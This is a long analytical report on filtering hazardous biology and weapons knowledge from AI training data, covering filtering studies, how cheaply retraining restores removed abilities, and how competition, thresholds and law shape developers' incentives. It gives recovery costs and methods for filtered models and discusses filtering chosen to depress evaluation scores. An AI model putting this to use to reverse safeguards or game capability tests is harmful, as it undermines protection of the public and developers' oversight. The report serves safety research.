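OpenAI already sells a restricted model to life scientists. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the vetted customers. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) adds the drug maker Novo Nordisk and says that eligible organisations worldwide could use the model from September. Published prices took effect in October, and the latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, followed at the end of that month. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

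OpenAI described how this access works for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Before approving a customer, OpenAI checks that the customer has a legitimate purpose, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who uses the model. The customer must then limit access to staff who need it. The model answers advanced biology questions that the general model would refuse, but it still refuses requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI monitors for misuse but doesn't block answers in real time, although it does so for its more widely available flagship models.

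The product shows that a developer can restrict biology skills to vetted customers and charge for them, but it isn't an example of O'Brien's proposal. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further in the life sciences, and it rates both models as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The public version therefore keeps much of its biology skills, and OpenAI relies on later safeguards to control how people use it.

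The gains from the extra training were modest. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5 percent on OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, compared with 25.1 percent for GPT-5.5. It scored 21.6 percent on a genomics test, compared with 20.4 percent, and 63.2 percent on a test of laboratory work, compared with 55.8 percent. Much of what drug companies are paying for therefore seems to come from the underlying general model. If OpenAI had filtered that model broadly, it would have had to restore a great deal of biology knowledge before it could sell GPT-Rosalind. That gives the company a commercial reason to avoid broad filters, though OpenAI hasn't said this influenced its decisions.

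The results also suggest that some valuable biology can be separated from the most worrying kind. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to be more useful to drug researchers but didn't specifically train it on virology. The model did better than GPT-5.5 at drug chemistry and worse on a virology troubleshooting test. But it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every other biological and chemical risk test the two models shared, including one on knowledge relevant to making biological threats.

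Access still depends on belonging to an approved organisation. *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* (OpenAI, October 2026) offers sponsored access to eligible university laboratories, which extends the scheme beyond large companies. A student working alone, or a small clinic that can't meet the security requirements, would probably have to use the general model. Those users would lose the most if a developer combined this kind of scheme with a filtered general model.

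## Whether the protection lasts as models gain scale and tools

Filtering removes some useful science, which makes sense only if the protection lasts after the model is released. Models keep growing, many can now search the web, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Researchers have measured how well filtering works as models get larger or are retrained, but mostly on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

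### Filtering single tokens

The most favourable results on model size come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published in January 2026. They tried to keep medicine out of a model while leaving biology in. They filtered individual tokens because a few words on an unwanted subject can sit inside an otherwise harmless document, which a document filter must either keep or discard whole. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

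Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal signals into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They had Claude describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than only the last word.

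Running this method over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on it. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, since only context shows whether "virus" means a disease or a piece of software. On web text it had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, which O'Brien's team had used for documents.

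Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. In loss masking, the model processes the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a blank placeholder, so the model never processes the original.

Researchers compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, varying the threshold to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

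A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data, but this may depend on how the data is filtered. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

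### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the estimate was less than one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training compute with token removal, and about one-thirtieth with document filtering.

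Rathi and Radford increased the training data along with the model, so these compute ratios are roughly the squares of the ratios in model size. By that rule, document filtering left the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. Token removal left it predicting about as well as an unfiltered model with a little over 20 million. They trained no model that small, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to rest on extrapolating the trend line.

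Each improvement in prediction takes much more computing than the last, so a 7,000-fold gap in computing corresponds to only a moderate gap in the filtered model's medical ability.

An attacker wouldn't need 7,000 times as much computing, because retraining a finished model takes far less than training a new one. Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. Compared with a model treated with a leading unlearning method, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. That is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. Larger models also needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining, and this share fell faster for unlearning.

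Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, testing models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their explanation is that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from filtered data. A larger model gains more from facts specific to the subject, which are missing from filtered data.

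Their result provides little evidence about biological weapons, because in the runs that compared model sizes they kept virology in the data and removed computer security, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so they couldn't measure how much chance affected the results at the largest sizes.

### Protein models and an $80 repair

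In an October 2026 study involving the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald and colleagues tested the effects of model size and retraining in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

Filtering had a selective effect that grew with model size. The drop in performance at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins was statistically significant only in the two largest models, and it was nearly twice as large in the larger of the two. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11 percent of the data) had almost two-thirds of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent).

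But retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost ability at every size. The table shows how much computing the retraining needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at filling in missing parts of viral proteins. One exaFLOP is a billion billion operations. The costs for the smaller models assume the same price per operation as the team's cost figure for the largest model.

| Parameters | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
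|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

Even for the largest model, this is less than half a percent of the compute used in pretraining. Restoring its ability to predict the effects of mutations cost even less, about $16 to $23. The repair slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but by much less than it improved performance on viral ones.

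Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times as large would cost up to about $8,000, which a small group could afford. If it rose with the square of size, restoring that model would cost up to about $800,000. The last step in the table looks closer to the lower estimate, but the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

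Their results also conflict with Rathi and Radford's in that the share of pretraining data needed for recovery rose with the size of the protein models instead of falling. This may be partly because Maiwald's team trained every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more, which makes any given amount of recovery data a smaller share of the total.

### Why the language models recovered less

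The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* still had less hazardous biology knowledge than the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of retraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing that filter would cost less than $100. They put a single retraining run at about $50, but that run only partly reversed the filter.

The run used about 12 exaFLOPs, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token. That is not much less than the protein repair used, so compute does little to explain why the protein model recovered fully and the language model did not.

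Ease of access to the removed data probably explains more. Anyone can download viral protein sequences sorted by species, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. Text that teaches weapons work is harder to collect. Rathi and Radford's filtered language models did catch up, which fits this explanation because medical papers are plentiful.

The protein task was also narrower. The protein model was retrained and tested on filling in viral proteins, while the language model was retrained on papers and tested on biology exam questions. The language model was more than twice as large, so the same amount of computing covered only about 300 million tokens, compared with roughly 800 million to 1.3 billion for the protein model. A longer run might have closed the gap in the language model too.

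A filter's value to a developer depends on how easily an attacker can replace the text it removed. Much of the hazardous text in a pretraining corpus comes from the public web, where an attacker who knows which pages matter can also look for it.

### Partial recovery in Evo 2

Evo 2, a DNA model trained without viruses that infect animals and plants, is a useful check because its developers used the filter as a safeguard in a released model. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) retrained the 7-billion-parameter version. After 28.9 chip-hours, which would cost about $116 at the price Maiwald's team used, the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in human viruses rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That was close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

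Less than one chip-hour of retraining was enough for the model to recover its ability to predict the sequences of close relatives of the viruses in the retraining data. It improved much less on more distant relatives, with no significant improvement in one of the two cases tested.

Wei and colleagues also found useful signals in Evo 2 before any retraining. A simple statistical model using its internal signals reached a correlation of 0.159. But the same method reached about 0.10 with Llama, a language model that Meta had not trained on DNA, so much of Evo 2's score may not depend on knowledge of viruses. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and don't think anyone could readily exploit them.

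Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also got a partial recovery in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Their retrained Evo 2 predicted the sequences of unfamiliar human viruses slightly better than a control version retrained on viruses of bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a test of recognising mutations that help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies, the retrained model scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialised tool. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that in March 2026 an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to get a similar partial recovery in a weekend for about $760, though they judge the present risk of misuse to be low.

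Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so these studies can't show what share of the lost ability came back. Maiwald and colleagues trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models partly to measure that share.

### Facts from search tools

Retraining a model to restore filtered knowledge requires a copy of its weights and some skill. A search tool might supply that knowledge without either, which is why Jerry Wei expected filtering to become less effective. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues supports part of this argument.

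In that test, the researchers supplied the relevant text, but an agent has to decide what to search for, tell good sources from bad ones and combine what it finds over many steps. A model that knows little about a subject may do this badly, or its general skill may be enough. Neither O'Brien's team nor Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models that had to search for themselves, so any estimate of how much protection remains in that case is still a forecast.

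The evidence that search helps models in general is stronger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in OpenAI's earlier work, web browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk.

Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even if models could find the missing facts, because a filtered model's longer reasoning would give a deployment classifier more to check, but they didn't test this.

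### Working out what the filter removed

A model that reasons well enough might work out the filtered information without looking anything up. People originally developed each existing weapon from more ordinary science, and a narrow filter leaves most of that science in the training data. Some readers of Jerry Wei's post made this argument, adding that models should be able to infer more of what is missing as they get better at generalising. Another reader objected that nobody had offered evidence for it.

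Rathi and Radford raise the related possibility of what they call "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering would become more effective as models grew, then less effective once models could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter missed. Their experiments showed only the initial increase in effectiveness. But filtering weakened quickly when they added errors to the classifier's labels, so missed examples already matter in small models.

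The protein study provides some evidence on whether a model can make up for filtered data using the data that remains. Filtered models got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, and training the largest one further on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. But when the team removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families. The team concluded that the models depended on data from each family and did not readily generalise from others.

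This evidence is about patterns that carry over from one kind of protein to another. These models don't reason in steps, so researchers can still only predict whether a strong reasoning model could rederive weapons knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry.

A model could more plausibly rederive general principles than practical details, many of which scientists learned by trying things and seeing what failed. A model can't confirm such details by reasoning alone, although a user with a laboratory could test its suggestions. Even when a model can rederive a method, doing so would probably take longer and produce more mistakes than recalling a published one.

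### Evidence from commercial-scale models

Developers have published very little about filtering in large commercial models. The closest evidence for biology comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The researchers concluded that halving the data had made no substantial difference.

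The comparison tests the effect of the halving rather than the CBRN filter, though Casper and colleagues took it to mean that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective. If o4-mini's data went through a similar CBRN filter, comparing the two models couldn't reveal that filter's effect. Halving is also a weak test of filtering in general, because a fact that appears in many documents will usually still appear in the half that remains.

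Wallace and colleagues also retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, to simulate an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. The retrained model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below its threshold for high biological risk. Without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare it with, there is no way to tell whether filtering helped keep the scores down.

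Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about hacking. It can't isolate the effect of the pretraining filter because Moonshot had also changed the later training. Anthropic's unpublished experiments with CBRN filters may have used larger models than the academic studies did.

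## Competition, reputation and regulation as incentives

A developer also has to consider how customers, competitors and regulators would respond to filtering. Customers can compare models' science scores before they buy, but nobody sees an attack that a filter prevented. The danger is also much harder to measure than the loss of a contract with a drug company. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the possibility that AI will help individuals make CBRN weapons is "not yet empirically established" and cannot be estimated from solid real-world statistics.

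OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) illustrates what developers advertise. It reports that the larger model scored 80.1 percent on a graduate-level science test and nearly matched OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of health conversations. It adds that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can be important. OpenAI also sells GPT-Rosalind-6 to life-science companies. A filter broad enough to lower scores on science and health tests would give customers a reason to choose another developer's model.

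Competition also reduces the safety benefit of filtering, because an attacker who can't get an answer from one model can try another. The effect depends on how far behind competitors are. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills and found that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap in biology is similar and only the leading developer filtered, filtering would keep dangerous knowledge from attackers for less than a year.

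### An example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each sell $100 million of services a year to life-science customers, and each can either keep dual-use biology in its training data or filter it out broadly. All the figures in this example are invented.

- If only one developer filters, it loses $30 million in sales, and its rival gains $25 million of that. If both filter, each loses only $5 million, because customers have no better model to switch to.
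- The expected harm from misuse is $80 million a year if both keep the data and $20 million if both filter. If only one filters, the harm is still $70 million, because most attackers switch to the other model.
- Each developer bears 20 percent of the total harm, whichever model the attacker used, because an attack would damage the whole industry's reputation. The public bears the rest.

The table shows A's results in millions of dollars. B's are the same with the roles reversed. The last column adds a $50 million contract open only to developers that filter. If A and B both qualify, they split it equally.

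| A's choice | B's choice | A's sales | Total harm | A's share of harm | A's result | A's result with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 100 | 80 | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| Filter | Keep | 70 | 70 | 14 | 56 | 106 |
| Keep | Filter | 125 | 70 | 14 | 111 | 111 |
| Filter | Filter | 95 | 20 | 4 | 91 | 116 |

Without the contract, A does better by keeping the data whatever B does. If B keeps it, A gets 84 by keeping and 56 by filtering. If B filters, A gets 111 by keeping and 91 by filtering. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both keep the data and get 84 each, although both would get 91 if both filtered.

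Caring more about the harm doesn't necessarily lead a developer to filter. Suppose developer A weighed a dollar of harm as heavily as a dollar of its own sales. If developer B kept the hazardous data, A would still keep it, because filtering alone would cost A $30 million in sales and prevent only $10 million of harm. A would filter only if it expected B to do the same.

If a rule required both developers to filter, each would get a payoff of 91 instead of 84, and the harm to the public would fall from $48 million to $12 million. Companies in this position might therefore support such a rule even if they wouldn't filter voluntarily, as long as they trusted the regulator to enforce it against their rivals.

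A large enough customer could have the same effect. With the $50 million contract, filtering is the better choice whatever the other developer does. A smaller contract might persuade only one of them. At $35 million, A would filter if B kept the data, since it would get 91 instead of 84. But B would then get 111 by keeping the data and only 108.5 by filtering and sharing the contract. The developer that filtered would serve the cautious customer, and the other would serve everyone else, including most of the attackers.

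The example assumes that filtering loses a developer many sales, which is plausible only for a broad filter. If a narrow filter prevented as much harm as a broad one without customers noticing any loss, each developer would choose it without a rule or contract requiring it. Competition is therefore a serious obstacle mainly if Wei is right that an adequate filter has to be broad. Chen and colleagues' results were more encouraging than Wei's account.

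### Competition in real decisions

There is little direct evidence that competition has changed a decision about CBRN filtering. OpenAI and Anthropic have said the most about the practice, and neither cites competitors as a reason for or against it. Wei's worry that a broadly filtered model would be much less useful for science could equally reflect a commercial motive or a wish to help scientists.

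Competition affects safeguards more generally. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the adjustment clause.

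OpenAI's announcement concerns safeguards in general and doesn't mention data filtering, which would be hard to adjust in response to a competitor's release. A company can loosen a deployment classifier within days of such a release, but to undo a data filter it would have to train the model further on the text the filter removed.

The closest example of competitors influencing a filter is Moonshot's removal of hacking-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability, which depends partly on other companies' models. This is evidence that competitors' models can affect how much a developer tries to achieve with a filter, but it doesn't show that competition stopped anyone from filtering CBRN data.

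### What gpt-oss gained from the GPT-4o filters

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, shortly after it began treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT agent, as "High" capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues explain that a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Also in August, OpenAI put GPT-5 in this category as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it belonged there, and released it with the safeguards the category requires.

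A finding of High capability meant only extra safeguards for GPT-5, but it would have called the release of gpt-oss into question, because OpenAI can't add safeguards to an open-weight model after release. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason to filter gpt-oss's training data than a closed model's. OpenAI hasn't described its reasoning this way, and says only that it filtered the data to improve the model's safety.

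The filter also took little extra work, because OpenAI had already built it for GPT-4o. The high science and health scores suggest that filtering didn't make gpt-oss unattractive to users, although people outside OpenAI have no unfiltered version to compare, so they can't tell whether it would have scored higher.

The filter's contribution to safety is less clear. Wallace and colleagues found that halving some of the biology data had made no substantial difference. They saw a possible advantage in this, since attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That would make releasing the model less worrying, but it would also mean that removing the data had achieved little.

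OpenAI based its case for release mainly on two other findings. One was that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold even after OpenAI's researchers had retrained it to be as dangerous as they could. The other was that the model wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

The finding about other open-weight models depended on what competitors had released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model, though not as well as o3. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If anything, the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was, because OpenAI hadn't retrained their models to bring out their most dangerous abilities.

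Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons with existing open models than in its earlier releases, because it can do little about an open-weight model after release. This is a reasonable way to judge how much harm a single release adds. But it weakens the incentive to filter, since a developer only has to match the most capable open model that someone else has already released. If every developer reasoned this way, open models could gradually become more dangerous without any single release adding much.

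Outsiders can't check how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's testing under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them.

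METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below the threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. Every model in OpenAI's comparison, including the retrained gpt-oss, scored below the median expert's 42 percent on ProtocolQA. When a rating depends so heavily on one kind of skill, even a small loss of that skill could determine whether the developer can release the model. The GPT-4o filter may have contributed to such a loss, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that would show whether it did.

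OpenAI gained some favourable publicity when Fortune quoted its statement about the filter in an article on *Deep Ignorance*. That paper had appeared around the same time and reported much better results from filtering than OpenAI found.

### How a capability threshold can reward filtering

Anthropic's safety policy, like OpenAI's, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Its ASL-3 Standard applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

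Meeting the standard is expensive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower and more powerful ones that review them afterwards, and a process for vetting customers who need exemptions. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. To prevent theft of the weights, it uses more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The classifiers also block some harmless questions, so crossing the threshold can make a model less useful to biologists.

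A filter that kept a model below the threshold would save all of this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the safeguards cost $20 million a year and a filter costs $5 million a year in lost sales. The filter is then financially worthwhile if it raises the probability of avoiding the safeguards by more than 25 percentage points (5 divided by 20).

Anthropic requires the stronger safeguards unless it has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so a filter saves the developer nothing if it leaves doubt about whether the model qualifies. The developer also has to decide on the filter before pretraining, when it doesn't yet know how capable the model will be. The filter is unnecessary for this purpose if the model would have been far below the threshold anyway. If the model is far above the threshold even with the filter, the developer pays for both the filter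 and the safeguards.

A company also saves less by staying below a threshold once it has built the safeguards, because it can reuse much of the software, security and staff for its next model. Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1 percent to computing costs. The financial incentive to stay below a threshold is therefore probably strongest just before a company's first model reaches it. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, and OpenAI was treating models as High in biology by that summer.

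Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, filtering its training data doesn't necessarily help the developer meet the requirements that follow. Anthropic lists the measures it uses to meet each deployment requirement of the ASL-3 Standard, and data filtering isn't among them. Filtering might still help the company avoid the standard by keeping a model below the threshold.

Developers may also choose what to filter based on the tests they expect to face. If a company knows that its rating depends on questions about laboratory protocols, removing protocols from the training data may lower the score by more than it lowers the danger. Keeping the tests secret from outsiders doesn't prevent this, because the company that sets the threshold also trains the model. Anthropic withholds some of its CBRN thresholds and results from the public because it considers them too sensitive, but it shares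 its complete assessment with outside testing partners, who could at least notice signs of such filtering.

### The claim about Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 may be an example of a company filtering to stay below a threshold, as the forum comment on Wei's post claimed.

Anthropic's published account confirms that the company couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, but it doesn't confirm that the company filtered CBRN data. The training-data section of the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 uses the same vague phrase about "deduplication and classification" as Anthropic's summaries for later models, and the section on CBRN tests doesn't mention data filtering.

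The test results fit the comment but only weakly support it. Opus 4 gave better answers than experts to 17 of 33 questions on biological weapons, compared with 18 for two earlier Claude models. Yet it did much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on long tasks about planning how to obtain a virus. On one of these it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign of ASL-3 ability. A filter that removed facts but left general skill could produce this pattern.

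But a difference of one question means very little, and Anthropic considers this test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. Anthropic also gives models search tools in its knowledge tests, which would hide some of a filter's effect. The improvement on long tasks could simply reflect Opus 4's progress in using tools and doing multi-step work.

The timing of Anthropic's decisions is some evidence against the motive in the comment. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't determined that they were necessary. It wanted to gain experience with them and be ready before they became mandatory. A company counting on a filter to avoid these protections would have had less reason to commit to them in advance. Still, Anthropic might have filtered the data before making that decision, or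 wanted the option of switching the protections off later. When it launched Opus 4, it said it might do so if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiment three months after Anthropic released Opus 4. They connect it with Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company commits to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. They don't mention Opus 4 or present filtering as a way to stay below a threshold. The comment may well be accurate, since its author seems familiar with Anthropic's work, but these documents don't confirm that Anthropic filtered CBRN data out of the model's training data or explain why it would have.

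### What the law rewards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. The code gives developers a reason to consider filtering but doesn't require it. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can choose other measures, such as refusal training or monitoring of inputs and outputs.

The EU's standard form for describing training data does even less to encourage hazardous-data filtering. It includes a question about how the developer removed illegal content, but much of the text that a CBRN filter targets, such as virology papers, is legal. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answers this question with "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" and doesn't mention weapons. It entered "Not applicable" in the optional field for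 other information, much as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that filtered CBRN data carefully could submit the same form as one that didn't filter it at all.

Proposals in the US Congress in late 2026 would go further by requiring government approval before release or making developers liable for some kinds of harm. None had become law by early December. Either approach could change the result of the two-developer example.

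Suppose the law made A and B each pay for all the harm people did with its model. If both kept the data, each would pay half of the $80 million and end up with $60 million. If A filtered and B didn't, and attackers used only B's model, A would pay nothing and end up with $70 million, while B would pay $70 million and end up with $55 million. If both filtered, each would pay $10 million and end up with $85 million. Filtering would be the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did.

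Liability works as an incentive here because A benefits when attackers switch to B's model, even though the total harm hardly changes. But a court would have to establish which model an attacker used and how much it helped, which would be especially hard for an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. A startup with few assets might also ignore the risk of damages far larger than it could pay. And the law would have to cover weapons users made deliberately, not only harm caused by a model acting on its own.

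Whether an approval requirement encouraged filtering would depend on what the regulator tested. If it tested a closed model with its deployment classifiers, the developer could pass without filtering. If it tested the model without those safeguards, to account for jailbreaks or theft, filtering would be one of the few ways to improve the result. For an open-weight model, a regulator would presumably want to know what the model could do after retraining, which would favour filters that are hard to reverse. Competitors would need approval too, so a developer would worry less about losing customers by filtering.

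New laws could also make developers more secretive. If a company tests a filter, finds that it removes dangerous knowledge and then decides not to use it, records of the test could be used against the company in court. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report such tests, or by requiring all developers to report them.

### Publicity and copyright

Companies gain little public credit for a filter because outsiders can't easily tell whether it works. In August 2025 the UK AISI wrote that the effectiveness of developers' safeguards wasn't publicly known. Users can see a chatbot refuse a dangerous request, but they can't see what was left out of its training data. Open-weight developers, who have the most to gain from filtering, don't seem to use it much in their marketing. When O'Brien warned that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, one reader,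 who had seen little on the subject from open-source developers, asked which companies he meant.

Announcing a filter can also hurt a developer's reputation. Researchers may look for what the filter missed, as happened to Moonshot when O'Brien called its results weak. Scientists might object that the company had made its model worse at biology, and customers might wonder what else it had removed. A company could therefore reasonably decide to filter without mentioning it.

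Copyright gives developers another reason to disclose little about their filtering. Stella Biderman told Fortune that AI companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks. A useful description of a filter would include the number of documents removed and their sources. If those documents included journal articles or textbooks, the publishers would learn that the company had copied them and might reasonably suspect that it had kept many others.

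Describing a filter could be awkward for a developer even if the description named no sources. A company that can find and remove documents about nerve agents can presumably find other kinds of documents too, so an author who wanted a book removed from the training data could cite the filter as evidence that this was practical. The description could also make it harder to present the data as too large for anyone to know what is in it, which Biderman complained that OpenAI likes to do.

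The copyright risk explains why companies withhold details better than it explains why they say nothing about filtering. Chen and colleagues described their classifiers and results without identifying the documents they removed, and OpenAI disclosed that it used CBRN filters for GPT-4o and gpt-oss, but not how much data they removed. Other companies could make similar statements without telling publishers much about their data. Biderman's explanation also concerns only what companies disclose, not whether copyright discourages them from filtering.

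## Why filtering spread slowly before 2025

Competition, copyright and the lack of public credit discouraged hazardous-data filtering as much in 2023 as they did later, so they can't explain why interest in it rose in 2025. Several other explanations involve events with known dates, so they can be checked against the record. A lack of tools is one of these explanations, and it can be ruled out.

### What developers filtered before 2025

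By 2023, developers had spent years removing duplicates, low-quality pages and sexual or abusive text from their training data. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, dropped pages containing words from a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce "inappropriate erotic text content". *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also summarises other developers' disclosures, reports that OpenAI used word lists and purpose-built classifiers for this.

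O'Brien and colleagues later filtered biology content with the same two components as OpenAI's GPT-4 filter, a blocklist and a classifier. To filter out weapons content, OpenAI would have needed new terms and labelled examples, but not a new kind of software. The idea was not new either, since *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 paper as having proposed filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data.

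OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, applied after pretraining, to control GPT-4's behaviour. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer.

### Early evidence that filtering could backfire

The best early study of filtering's side effects was DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents that an automatic classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They tried three thresholds, which removed 15, 43 and 78 percent of the documents.

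Filtering reduced toxicity. Given the start of a toxic text and 25 attempts to continue it, the unfiltered model produced toxic text at least once for 87 percent of the prompts, compared with 41 percent for the most strictly filtered model. But the strictly filtered model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent.

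Filtering also hurt the models' performance more on text about women than on text about men, and more on African-American English than on the English of white Americans. This was partly because the classifier tended to mistake mentions of minority groups for abuse. For example, 30 percent of the strictest model's outputs that the classifier rated as probably toxic contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the outputs with the highest toxicity scores to be harmless.

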